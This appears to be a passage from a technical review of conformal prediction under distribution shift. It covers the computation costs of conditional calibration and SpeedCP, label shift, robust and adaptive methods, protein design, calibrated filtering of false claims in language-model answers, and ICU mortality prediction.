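The randomised version removes this excess. It draws a number U uniformly between −α and 1 − α and accepts a score if η is below U. In the example, U exceeds 0.2 half the time, which gives a cut-off of 8. Otherwise the cut-off is 6, with coverage of 3/5. Average coverage is exactly 70%. Gibbs and colleagues prove that this randomisation makes coverage exact for every shift in a finite-dimensional class, without assuming that the scores are continuous. As with a random centre, two runs on the same patient can give different sets.

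### Why a finite list of shifts is cheap

For a finite-dimensional class without a penalty, even the ten fits of a binary search are unnecessary. The pinball loss is piecewise linear, so the regression is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and constraints. Its solution normally passes exactly through d of the scores, where d is the number of basis functions, and those d examples determine the whole threshold function, just as two points determine a line.

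Gibbs and colleagues fit this regression once to the calibration data. For each new input, they add the new example and raise its guessed score S. The same d examples determine the solution until S reaches a value at which another example must replace one of them. Standard sensitivity analysis formulas from linear programming give that value without a search. In the example above, the changes come at 6 and 8. Each change requires an update involving d examples rather than a new fit to all n + 1.

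The reported timings are from a 2020 MacBook Pro with an Intel Core i5 processor and 16 GB of memory, using Gaussian inputs and a threshold linear in those inputs. The single regression on the calibration data took most of the time. The time depended much more on the number of basis functions than on the number of calibration examples. Across a wide range of both, the updates were substantially faster than running even one new quantile regression for each new input.

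Guaranteeing coverage in ten overlapping groups takes little more than an ordinary laptop. Jung and colleagues use even less computation because they fit the quantile regression to the calibration data alone and use the same fitted function for every new input. But their coverage can fall well below the target when there are many groups for the amount of data, and updating the fit for each new input is fast enough that speed is a weak reason to prefer their method.

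### Why kernel classes are expensive

With a kernel class, the threshold can vary smoothly in almost any way, and it has one coefficient for each of the n + 1 examples. The penalty on complicated thresholds is quadratic, so the linear-programming update no longer applies. Binary search fits a new kernel regression at each step, and each new input requires a separate search.

With 2,400 calibration images and 600 new ones, ten search steps per new image require 6,000 regressions, each with 2,401 coefficients and about 5.8 million pairwise similarities. The user also has to choose the penalty strength, λ. Trying 20 values with five-fold cross-validation adds 100 fits, and trying each value with ten kernel bandwidths raises that to 1,000. According to *SpeedCP*, Gibbs and colleagues limit this computation by fixing the bandwidth and searching only a preset grid of λ.

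### Following the solution instead of refitting

The SpeedCP algorithm solves the same penalised regression without starting again at each step. Most examples have a score strictly above or below their threshold, which fixes their dual values at 1 − α or −α. Only the examples exactly on the threshold, called the elbow set, have unknown dual values. As long as this set does not change, every coefficient is a linear function of the guessed score S.

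1. Find the smallest S at which the new example lies on its own threshold.
2. Solve a small system of equations for the elbow set, which gives the rate at which each coefficient changes with S.
3. Raise S to the next value at which some example joins or leaves the elbow set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the new example leaves the set, or, in the randomised version, until its dual value reaches U.

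The last value of S is the largest acceptable score. A similar path algorithm computes the solutions used to choose λ, starting with a large λ and lowering it from one change of the elbow set to the next. Between changes, the kernel coefficients are linear in λ and the coefficients of the unpenalised part are linear in 1/λ, so one pass gives the solution for every λ in the range. The user still has to try each bandwidth separately.

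Each step inverts a matrix with one row for each elbow example and each basis function. In the worst case, every example is in the elbow set and the inversion takes on the order of (n + d)³ operations, so doubling the data would multiply the work by eight. In the reported simulations, the elbow set was tiny. With 5,000 examples, it contained about 7 on average along the path for S, and the path had about 13 changes. With 500 examples, it contained about 5 on average, and the path had about 6 changes.

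Total running time still grew faster than the sample size, from 12 seconds for 1,000 examples to 24 for 2,000 and 191 for 5,000. Going from 2,000 to 5,000 examples multiplied the data by 2.5 and the running time by about eight. Each job had four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and no graphics processor. At eight bytes per number, 4 GB holds the pairwise similarities of about 22,000 examples, so an implementation that stores them all would run out of memory on that machine with a calibration set of 100,000.

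SpeedCP can also compute similarity from a learned low-dimensional summary of the input, such as a few principal components of a neural network's internal features. This helps because distances between raw high-dimensional inputs are a poor measure of similarity. Using the summary does not reduce the number of pairs, and it saved no time on the brain scans described below.

### Timings on three kinds of data

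The researchers compared five methods, all with a 90% target. Conditional calibration used a kernel class and MOSEK, a commercial optimisation program.

The synthetic data came from mixtures of three hidden sources. Calibration inputs were spread over all mixtures, and test inputs were concentrated near one source. Each run had 300 calibration and 100 test points. SpeedCP took 22 seconds (0.22 per prediction), and conditional calibration took 1,333 seconds (13 per prediction). Posterior conformal prediction, which groups inputs by the distribution of their errors, took 142 seconds. The published table also gives 22 seconds for randomly localized conformal prediction, but this is probably a misprint because that method needed about one second for five times as many test points in the next experiment.

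In that experiment, a neural network predicted an energy gap for molecules in QM9, a standard collection of small molecules. Each run used 500 calibration and 500 test molecules.

| Method | Total time | Time per prediction | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Under 0.01 s | Under 0.02 ms | 1.12 |
| Randomly localized | 1.2 s | 2.3 ms | 1.55 |
| SpeedCP | 31 s | 62 ms | 1.14 |
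| Posterior conformal | 38 s | 76 ms | 1.53 |
| Conditional calibration, kernel class | 1,531 s | 3.1 s | 1.92 |

SpeedCP made five times as many predictions here as on the synthetic data but took only 1.4 times as long, so a good part of its time probably goes to work that doesn't grow with the number of predictions, such as tuning. Each further prediction therefore likely takes less than 62 milliseconds. On a second collection, QM7b, the two kernel methods took 33 and 1,890 seconds.

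SpeedCP took 31 seconds longer than split conformal prediction and produced sets of about the same size. Its coverage was close to 90% in every region of the summary space, whereas split conformal prediction had too little coverage in some regions.

The brain-scan experiment used 2,000 images to train a classifier to distinguish healthy scans from tumours, 2,400 to calibrate and 600 to test, with 256 features from the classifier's last layer. SpeedCP took 244 seconds, or 0.41 seconds per test image, and 270 seconds when its class included the predicted label. Posterior conformal prediction took 162 seconds and random localization took 3.5 seconds. Reducing the 256 features to eight principal components did not speed up SpeedCP, which took 286 seconds with the reduced features.

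The gain in coverage was small. Split conformal prediction covered 88.8% of images classified as healthy and 90.3% of those classified as tumours. SpeedCP with the predicted label covered 90.2% and 90.1%. Separate calibration for the two predicted labels would guarantee the same group coverage in a fraction of a second, so these data give little reason to spend more computation on a kernel class. Random localization gave exactly the same results as split conformal prediction, because in 256 dimensions its weights were nearly equal.

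The set sizes for the scans are also hard to interpret. The reported size is the average threshold on the distance between the classifier's output and the label, coded as 0 or 1. It was 0.28 for SpeedCP with the predicted label and 0.35 for split conformal prediction. If the classifier gives a tumour probability of 0.4, the distances are 0.4 and 0.6, so the set is empty at either threshold. A lower threshold produces more empty sets, which may not help a radiologist.

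### Tuning data and solver error

The coverage theorem for kernel classes applies only if the user chooses λ and the bandwidth on labelled examples that are not also used for calibration. Using half of 300 calibration examples for tuning raises the standard deviation of coverage across calibration samples from about 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points, even for a single threshold.

Most of the SpeedCP experiments instead used the calibration data for tuning, as Gibbs and colleagues did. In a direct comparison on synthetic data, this gave nearly the same coverage as a separate tuning sample, and if anything slightly too much. Average coverage stayed near 90% for all 25 combinations of λ and bandwidth tested, while the size of the sets varied, so tuning seems to matter mainly for width. The SpeedCP paper still recommends a separate sample when there is enough data.

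Solver error is harder to notice. The coverage proof uses the exact minimum, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction in the class. If the solver stops early and leaves an average slope of 0.02 in the direction of a constant threshold, coverage shifts by 2 percentage points. On the synthetic data, conditional calibration missed 12.3% of answers with one prediction model and 12.4% with another, against a target of 10%. Its coverage was far from the target in several regions, and its sets were 34% larger than SpeedCP's with the first model. The researchers attribute this to the solver's approximate solutions.

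That explanation is plausible, since both methods minimise the same kind of loss. With the same settings, exact solutions would give the same thresholds, apart from the random draw. But the two implementations tuned their settings differently, which may explain some of the gap. The comparison comes from SpeedCP's own developers, and Gibbs and colleagues got close to the target coverage when they ran their implementation on the crime data with 650 calibration examples.

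The general-purpose solver failed on larger problems. A single run on the brain scans took over 50,000 seconds (about 14 hours) without converging. When the task was to predict citation counts on 5,000 arXiv abstracts, the solver had not finished after 30 hours, while SpeedCP took 9 seconds.

SpeedCP's coverage on the abstracts was still uneven. Its class included an indicator for each of five estimated topics, so average coverage should have been about 90% in each. Actual coverage was between 88% and 92% for three topics, 82% for quantum theory and 73% for machine learning. Split conformal prediction had lower coverage for quantum theory (76%) and machine learning (66%). SpeedCP's coverage for machine learning varied by 34 points between runs, which suggests that few test abstracts belonged to that topic, so chance may explain part of the shortfall. Tuning on the calibration data may also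 explain part of it.

### Expensive guarantees and restrictive ones

The table sets the work for each new input, beyond running the model, against the main restriction on each guarantee.

| Guarantee | Work for each new input | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, no shift | A stored threshold | No protection for particular inputs |
| Average coverage under one shift | A search through weighted scores | The user must know the likelihood ratio |
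| Coverage in separate groups | A stored threshold for each group | Enough examples in every group |
| Coverage under a finite class of shifts | A small linear-programming update | The user must choose the class, and it must be small for the amount of data |
| Coverage near the test input, with a random centre | New weights for all calibration examples | Few relevant input variables |
| Approximate coverage under smooth shifts, kernel class | A search with repeated kernel fits, or a path algorithm | Computation, memory and the choice of penalty |
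| Coverage in every group of a rich family | No efficient general algorithm | Wide sets as well as computation |

Only the methods in the last two rows require heavy computation. The last row is Barber and colleagues' method, which uses the largest threshold among all groups that contain the input.

Whether the kernel class is too slow to use depends on the number of predictions. A clinic that sees 100 patients a day would need about five minutes of computing a day at 3.1 seconds per prediction, which is no obstacle. Screening a million molecules at the QM9 speeds would take under 20 seconds with split conformal prediction, about 40 minutes with random localization, 17 hours with SpeedCP and 35 days with the general-purpose solver. The predictions are independent, so a user can divide them among many machines, but this does not make up for a missing likelihood ratio or too few labelled examples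 in a rare group.

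## Shifts these guarantees do not handle

Weighted conformal prediction and conditional calibration both assume that the distribution of answers given an input stays the same. If it changes, even exact weights do not restore coverage. In the clinic whose share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, exact weights raise the threshold until it covers 99% of younger and 84% of older patients, for an average of 90%. Now suppose the manufacturer also changes the drug, and prediction errors for older patients become 50% larger. The drug change does not affect the patients' ages, so the weights and the threshold stay the same. The threshold now covers only 65% of older patients, and average coverage is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79%.

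The user cannot detect this change from unlabelled records. A method that uses only the old labelled data and the new patients' ages returns the same prediction sets whether or not the drug has changed. To account for it, the user needs either outcomes from new patients or an assumption about how outcomes can change.

### Label shift

Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs while the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a pandemic, which makes a disease more common but doesn't change the symptoms it causes.

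Label shift usually changes the distribution of labels given an input. Suppose a rash is nine times as common among people with a disease as among people without it. If 1% of people have the disease, someone with the rash has it with probability 8%. If 10% have it, the probability is 50%. Weights based on symptoms cannot correct for this change in probability.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead weight each calibration example by its label's new share divided by its old share. To test a candidate label, their method puts that label's weight on the largest possible score and takes the weighted 1 − α quantile as the threshold, so the threshold can differ between labels. If the ratios are known, average coverage is at least 1 − α for any sample size.

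Label shift ratios are easier to estimate than covariate shift ratios, because there is one number per label instead of a function of the input. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of sick and 10% of healthy people in the old data, and 24% of new patients. If s is the share of new patients who are sick, then 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.24, so s is 20%. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, points out that this works only if the input distributions for the different labels are linearly independent. If the symptoms of one disease were an even mixture of those of two others, unlabelled records could not distinguish the first disease from an even mix of the other two. With estimated ratios, coverage reaches the target only in the limit of large samples.

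Another option is to set a separate threshold for each label, as for non-overlapping groups. Under label shift, each label's new examples are exchangeable with its old ones, so coverage is at least 1 − α for every label, however common each label becomes. This is called class-conditional coverage. The method needs enough calibration examples of each label, and its sets are larger when the classes are hard to tell apart.

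### Classes that fail while the average looks right

Separate thresholds for each class can fail if the inputs within each class also change. Han and Qu (2026) tested this in *The Label Complexity of Class Conditional Coverage under Distribution Shift*, using a classifier that recognises 60 human actions from the movements of a person's skeleton. They calibrated on one group of people and tested on another, with a 90% coverage target. Split conformal prediction averaged 88.1% coverage, but coverage was only 69.9% for the worst class and below 80% for ten of the 60 classes.

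Setting a separate threshold for each class from the old data raised coverage of the worst class to 77.2% and increased the average prediction set from 3.85 to 4.74 labels. When Han and Qu moved to another dataset recorded with a different sensor, average coverage fell to about 50%, coverage of the worst class was almost zero, and separate thresholds made hardly any difference. Sharma and Dutta tested image classifiers on sketches of objects and also found that coverage of the worst class was close to zero, although average coverage was about 86%.

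Han and Qu prove that old labels and new unlabelled inputs are not enough to repair this loss of coverage without making some sets larger than necessary. Suppose 5% of new inputs are clear examples of waving, and another 5% do not look like waving to the classifier. The inputs could be identical whether all or none of this second group are waving, so a method without new labels returns the same sets in both cases. If all of them are waving, they make up half of all waving examples, and 90% coverage of waving requires including "waving" in at least 80% of the group's sets. If none of them are, all of these inclusions are unnecessary.

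In the more extreme case where the new data could consist almost entirely of any one action, each action must be in at least about 90% of the sets, so the average set has at least about 54 of the 60 labels. The assumption of covariate shift or label shift rules out such cases and makes a repair without new labels possible again.

Otherwise, restoring coverage requires many new labels. With 19 new labels per class, average coverage in the six weakest classes was 75.7%, lower than the 79.3% that thresholds from the old data achieved. Thresholds from the new labels did better once there were about 42 per class. For every threshold to be finite while giving 95% confidence that all 60 classes have at least 90% coverage, the user needs 74 examples of each class, or 4,440 in total. Even with 149 per class, the prediction sets from these more cautious thresholds were 2.25 times as large as those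 from ordinary thresholds. Getting 74 examples of a class that makes up 0.1% of the data requires labeling about 74,000 random examples.

One approach uses the classifier's own predictions as labels for the new inputs. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proves a lower bound on this approach's average coverage when the shift is bounded, and enlarges the threshold to allow for the shift. For class-conditional coverage, Han and Qu found that even unlimited predicted labels improved efficiency by at most a small constant factor in the classes where coverage collapsed.

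### An unknown shift of limited size

The user can limit the size of the shift instead of specifying its kind. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) measure size by an f-divergence, the average of a convex function f of the likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions of input–answer pairs. With f(t) = (t − 1)², the divergence is the average squared distance of the ratio from 1. For the clinic's change in age mix, this is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.

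The user chooses a limit ρ, and the method finds the largest 1 − α quantile that the scores could have under any distribution within that limit. This turns out to be an ordinary quantile of the old scores at a higher level. For the squared distance, sets with coverage β before the shift have coverage of at least

β − √(ρβ(1 − β))

after it. For a 90% guarantee, the user must therefore calibrate at 96.1% if ρ = 0.1 and at 99.2% if ρ = 1. In the clinic, the 99.2% level nearly doubles the original threshold, whereas weighting by the known ratio raises it by 35%.

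If the true shift is within the limit ρ, average coverage is at least 1 − α minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of calibration examples. The guarantee covers changes in the answers as well as the inputs. Cauchois and colleagues estimate a plausible ρ from variation in the existing data, but they call this heuristic.

Ai and Ren (2025, *Not all distributional shifts are equal*) reduce the extra width by splitting the shift into two parts. They weight the calibration scores to correct for the change in inputs, which can be estimated from unlabelled data, and then raise the level of the weighted quantile to allow for a change of at most ρ in the distribution of answers at each input. Average coverage is at least 1 − α if the likelihood ratio is known, but it can fall short by an amount that depends on the estimation error if the ratio is estimated.

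In one simulation, a central range that contained 93.7% of Gaussian errors before the shift contained 90% after it, so errors fell outside the range 1.59 times as often. Exact weights alone would use the old 90% quantile, which covers only 86.4% after the shift. The proposed method raises the level to 93.7% and comes close to 90% coverage when ρ is set correctly. Cauchois and colleagues' method, which also allowed for the worst change in inputs, often returned infinite intervals.

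### Drift over time

If true answers arrive after each prediction, the user can adjust the sets continually without any assumption about the shift. In the adaptive conformal inference of Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the prediction set at time t uses a working miscoverage rate αₜ, which changes after each answer:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss and nine successes cancel out.

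The working rate can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the set contains every answer and above 1 it is empty. Total misses therefore cannot drift far from the target. For any sequence of data, the share of misses over T predictions differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000.

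Barber and Tibshirani describe this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the stream. Misses can cluster after a sudden change, or among older patients throughout the stream. If a shift requires lowering the working rate from 10% to 3%, the method needs at least 16 misses to do so. A larger step size speeds up this adjustment but makes the sets fluctuate more.

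Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a 90% coverage target. Adaptive conformal inference kept coverage over two-year windows close to 90% on all 12. They chose four stocks to show, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, because a fixed rate clearly failed on them, so we can't infer from these four how often a fixed rate fails.

The method also depends on which outcomes the user observes. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) points out that adaptive methods do not detect selection bias when the prediction sets influence which data the system collects. If a clinic gives the drug only to patients with promising intervals, it never learns how often its intervals would have missed the other patients' outcomes.

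### Models that choose their own inputs

A protein engineer might train a model on measured proteins and then use it to choose a brighter one. The distribution of brightness given the protein does not change, but the choice of new protein depends on the training data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. The ordinary covariate-shift weights assume that the new input is independent of the calibration data, so they are not valid if the same data are used for both training and calibration.

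Their solution recomputes the weight of each example for every candidate answer. The weight of example i is the probability that the design algorithm would have chosen that protein if trained on the other n examples, including the candidate, divided by the protein's original probability. Average coverage is at least 1 − α for any sample size if the algorithm ignores the order of the data and proposes only proteins that could have been in the training set.

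The engineer usually knows these probabilities, having chosen the algorithm, so there is no ratio to estimate. But a direct implementation takes a lot of computation. With 96 training proteins and a grid of 111 candidate answers, as in one of the paper's experiments, it needs 97 × 111 = 10,767 model fits per prediction. With ridge regression or a Gaussian process, 97 fits are enough. Alternatively, the engineer can set aside calibration data that play no part in training or design, which restores ordinary covariate shift.

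After several rounds of design, each new protein depends on all the earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) that conformal prediction can have valid average coverage for any joint distribution with a known density. The general method sums over every possible ordering of the data, which is impractical for more than a few examples. Repeated design needs fewer terms, but with 32 initial examples there are still about 5 × 10¹⁵ by the tenth round. Using only the last three rounds reduces this to about 69,000.

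This approximation has no exact guarantee, but in simulated protein design it maintained the target coverage over ten rounds, while unweighted and one-round methods did not. Some intervals were infinite because the design algorithm had moved too far from the data.

A designer can avoid such intervals by limiting how far the algorithm moves. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to actions) already known to be safe. It uses data from that policy to cap how much more likely a new policy may make any action. The method keeps the expected rate of violations below a limit set by the user, but it assumes that the environment's response to each action does not change.

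### What the user must know

| Kind of shift | What the user must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted change in answers | Labelled examples from the new population | Average coverage after recalibrating on them |
| Label shift | New label shares, or enough old examples of each label | Average coverage, or coverage for each label |
| Unknown shift of limited size | An upper limit on its size | Average coverage, apart from a small term in 1/n |
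| Covariate shift plus a limited change in answers | The likelihood ratio and a limit on the change | Average coverage, less the effect of errors in the ratio |
| Arbitrary drift | The true answer after each prediction | The long-run share of misses only |
| Feedback covariate shift | The rule that chooses the inputs | Average coverage; approximate after many rounds unless computed in full |

### Whether covariate shift is realistic

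Covariate shift is most plausible when the inputs determine the answer through a stable process, such as the way a protein's sequence determines its brightness, or when the user selects cases by recorded variables alone. It is less plausible when important causes are missing from the records. If the clinic's new older patients come from a kidney ward and the clinic does not record kidney function, they will respond differently from earlier patients of the same age. Cauchois and colleagues cite an argument by Michael Jordan that covariate shift is, in practice, no more plausible than more general shifts, especially when some causes are unobserved.

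Weighted conformal prediction fell short of an 80% coverage target in two tests that Ai and Ren ran on real data, though it did better than the unweighted method in both. In one, they trained a model to predict whether people in New York earn at least $50,000 and applied it in South Dakota. In the other, they used a study of how people share COVID-19 headlines to make predictions for a replication of that study. Errors in the estimated weights may explain part of the shortfall.

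Old data may not show which models are at risk of losing coverage. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, compared eight supply-chain prediction tasks that went through the same COVID-19 disruption and found that coverage dropped by very different amounts. Lee proposes using the share of a model's feature importance that falls on a single feature as a warning sign, which users can check before deployment. But none of the diagnostics that Sharma and Dutta computed from old data predicted the collapse in their image classifiers.

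Unlabelled data cannot test the covariate shift assumption, because it allows the new inputs to have any distribution that the old data overlap. Label shift is easier to contradict, since it requires the new input distribution to be a mixture of the old classes' input distributions. With labels from the new population, the user can at least check coverage. If the clinic follows up 100 new patients and its sets have 90% coverage, it would see 16 or more misses only about 4% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 79%, as in the drug example, it would see that many misses about nine times in ten.

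Passing this check does not establish covariate shift, because better predictions for younger patients could offset worse ones for older patients. Detecting this requires labels in each group, and with continuous inputs no test can detect every possible change. Ai and Ren suggest using a small labelled sample to estimate an upper limit on the change in answers, but leave methods for doing so to future work.

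Once the clinic has those 100 outcomes, it could also calibrate on them directly. Split conformal prediction would guarantee 90% average coverage for future patients from the same population, with no assumption about how that population differs from the old one. The covariate shift assumption is therefore most useful when new outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain, as with five-year survival, but then the user cannot check the assumption in time.

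## Use where errors are dangerous

A clinic that waits five years for outcomes has to rely on its prediction sets in the meantime. Those sets must contain the true answer for rare, dangerous inputs as well as typical ones, and they must be computed in time to use. The system should give a warning, such as a very wide set, when an input is unlike the calibration data, but its other sets must be small enough to act on.

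| Method | Rare, dangerous inputs | Speed | Inputs unlike the calibration data | Size of the sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Can miss all of them | Immediate | No warning | One threshold for everyone |
| Separate calibration for each group | Average coverage in each named group | Immediate | No warning within a group | Infinite in groups with too few examples |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Can miss all of them | Immediate | Infinite set if the likelihood ratio is right | Large if the weights are uneven |
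| Conditional calibration | Average coverage under the chosen shifts | Fast for a finite class, up to seconds for a kernel class | Infinite set only if a basis function takes an extreme value | Grows with the class |
| Random localization | Approximate coverage in neighbourhoods | Milliseconds | Infinite set if there are no neighbours | Often infinite with many input variables |

Few of these methods are too slow. A car that replans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each plan, which is enough for every method except those that use a kernel class. SpeedCP took 62 milliseconds per prediction on molecules, and at that rate predicting the paths of 20 pedestrians one after another would take 1.2 seconds.

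### Labelled examples for a rare group

The data requirement is harder to meet. With a 99% target, each group needs at least 99 labelled calibration examples before its threshold is finite. If one input in a thousand belongs to the group, a random sample must contain about 99,000 examples to include 99 members on average, and about 116,000 to include at least 99 with 95% probability. A 99.9% target would require about a million examples.

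With 99 examples, the threshold is the largest of their scores, so a single unusual example determines the width for the whole group. Coverage also varies widely by chance from one calibration sample to the next, and one sample in 20 gives less than 97%. A user who wants to be 95% sure of at least 99% coverage needs 299 examples from the group, or about 299,000 in all. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) makes the same general point using a medical imaging task. The guarantee holds for any calibration size, but its practical value depends heavily on that size.

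Conditional calibration does not lower the minimum number of calibration examples needed for a group whose indicator is in its function class. The new example's dual value can reach 1 − α only if the group's calibration examples offset it. Each can offset at most α, so at α = 0.01 the group needs at least (1 − α)/α = 99 of them.

If the records show who belongs to the group, a hospital can seek out 99 members without labeling the other 99,000 or so patients in a random sample. It can't do this for a group that nobody has thought of, even if errors there are dangerous. The trivial method of Barber and colleagues guarantees 99% coverage for every group that makes up at least one input in a thousand, by running split conformal prediction at a miscoverage rate of 0.01 × 0.001. It needs 99,999 examples, only slightly more than random sampling needs for one known group, but its threshold is the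 largest of the 99,999 scores.

### Filtering false claims from language-model answers

An answer from a language model can mix true and false statements. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a calibrated filter that removes doubtful statements:

1. Split each answer into separate claims, usually with another language model.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how often it recurs when the model answers the question again.
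3. For each calibration question, find the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true. This cut-off is the question's nonconformity score.
4. Use the conformal quantile of these scores as the cut-off for new answers.

With a 90% target, at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim. An empty answer counts as a success.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) replaced the single cut-off with conditional calibration, so the guarantee also holds for chosen features of the question, such as its topic. They tested it on GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions, with 2,354 calibration and 500 test questions in each of 100 random splits. At a 90% target, the filter kept 24% of the claims on average. Tuning a combination of four confidence scores on separate data raised this to 39%. GPT-3.5 also judged whether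 each claim agreed with a reference answer, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those judgements.

Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability that an answer has no false claims vary by question. They estimate the highest probability at which the filter would keep at least 70% of the claims, and include this level in the class of basis functions. Of the answers guaranteed at 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% are then free of false claims. On the medical questions, the guarantees ranged from 50% to 85%, and most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. The 63% figure is accurate, but few doctors would act on advice with a 37% chance of containing an error without checking it.

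In a second experiment, on short biographies, the filter allowed up to three false claims. With a single cut-off, the error rate varied with how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Conditional calibration held it close to the target at every level of popularity by retaining fewer claims about obscure people. The most obscure group was 1.5% of the data, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration biographies, which would be too few for a 99% guarantee.

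*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several filters on newer models. The paper's method predicts the score quantile from a numerical summary of the question, divides each score by this prediction, and applies one threshold. Its guarantee is marginal, so the evidence for even coverage across topics is experimental. The table gives the lowest and highest results among eight topics for Gemma-3 12B, with an 80% target.

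| Filter | Needs the topic | Coverage | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | No | 65–88% | 79–88% |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | No | 78–81% | 79–89% |
| Separate calibration for each topic | Yes | 79–81% | 80–88% |
| Cherian and colleagues | Yes | 81–83% | 85–93% |

Coverage became much more even, but every filter removed most of the text. Rubashevskii and colleagues' method also removed 81% of the correct claims, because the confidence scores separated true claims from false ones poorly. Both studies used small or old models. A model that makes fewer false claims would lose less text at the same target.

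High coverage can also come mostly from empty answers, since these contain no unsupported claims. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers from models that search for documents in several steps, using 60 questions from each of three collections, half for calibration and half for testing. With a 95% target, 95.8–97.2% of the filtered answers had no unsupported claim, compared with 56–76% before filtering, but only 10–51% still contained anything. For GPT-4o-mini on two of the collections, about 10% of answers were non-empty, and only 78% and 72% of those were fully supported. The filter was so strict partly because, with 30 calibration questions, the cut-off for a 95% target is the largest of the 30 scores.

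This guarantee does not limit the error rate among the answers the model gives, which is the rate a reader needs to know. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) targets that rate instead. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) try to avoid gaps in the text by multiplying the scores of all the claims in an answer and sampling only whole answers whose product exceeds a calibrated cut-off, with abstention as a fallback. On biographies and mathematics problems, the method's error rate, which still counts abstentions as correct, stayed close to the chosen rate. The method also gave more useful answers than filtering did, especially when claims depended on one another.

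### When the model, its settings or the questions change

The filter's guarantee requires calibration answers that resemble the answers in use. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the filter on 50 claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller open models. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced up to half of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought the share back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

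Changing a model's settings after calibration can have a similar effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the numerical precision of eight small models and the randomness of their output on four datasets. The distribution of scores changed even though the questions did not, so tests that used the same settings for calibration and deployment substantially overstated reliability. Weighting the questions would not correct this, because it is not covariate shift.

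In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied changes in the questions by calibrating on multiple-choice questions from one subject and testing on another. They tried all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects with 16 open models and a 90% target. Every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. They consider likelihood ratios for raw text infeasible, so they represent each question as 384 numbers and estimate the ratios from those. Even then, a new question's own weight can be so large that its prediction set contains every option, so they replace that weight with the largest calibration weight.

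Median coverage improved for all 16 models, with modestly larger sets, but the exact guarantee no longer holds. Coverage can fall short by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between the old and new questions, and that difference can't be measured without answers to the new questions. Replacing the weight also removes the warning that a question is unfamiliar, because it gets the same threshold as a familiar one.

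### Predicting death in intensive care

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital, using 106,488 records from 82 US hospitals. It calibrates and tests on different hospitals, with a 90% coverage target. Because hospitals differ in what they measure, it also calibrates separately for patients with and without one chosen measurement on record. With a model built from decision trees, coverage was 89.5% on average but 16.1% for patients who died. For the other 83.9% of the patients who died, the prediction set contained only survival or was empty.

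Fewer than 11% of the patients died, so good coverage of survivors was enough to keep the average near 90%. Multiplying the model's predicted odds of death by 4 raised coverage of patients who died to 59.3%, and dividing them by 4 lowered it to 2.4%. Average coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, and the model ranked patients by risk in the same order each time. Average coverage therefore did not indicate how often the sets included death for patients who died.

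Calibrating jointly by predicted risk and outcome raised coverage for patients who died to 90.8%. But the prediction sets then contained both outcomes for 63.7% of patients, and for those patients they are no use to a doctor.

You and colleagues also tested conditional calibration with three basis functions: a constant, the predicted risk and the share of missing measurements. Across groups of patients with and without each of about 100 measurements, the largest deviation from 90% coverage was 5.5 percentage points for conditional calibration and 12.5 for separate calibration by the one chosen measurement. For the two groups defined by that measurement, the deviations were 3.6 and 3.1 points. The smallest groups had only 65 test patients, so chance alone could produce deviations of several points.

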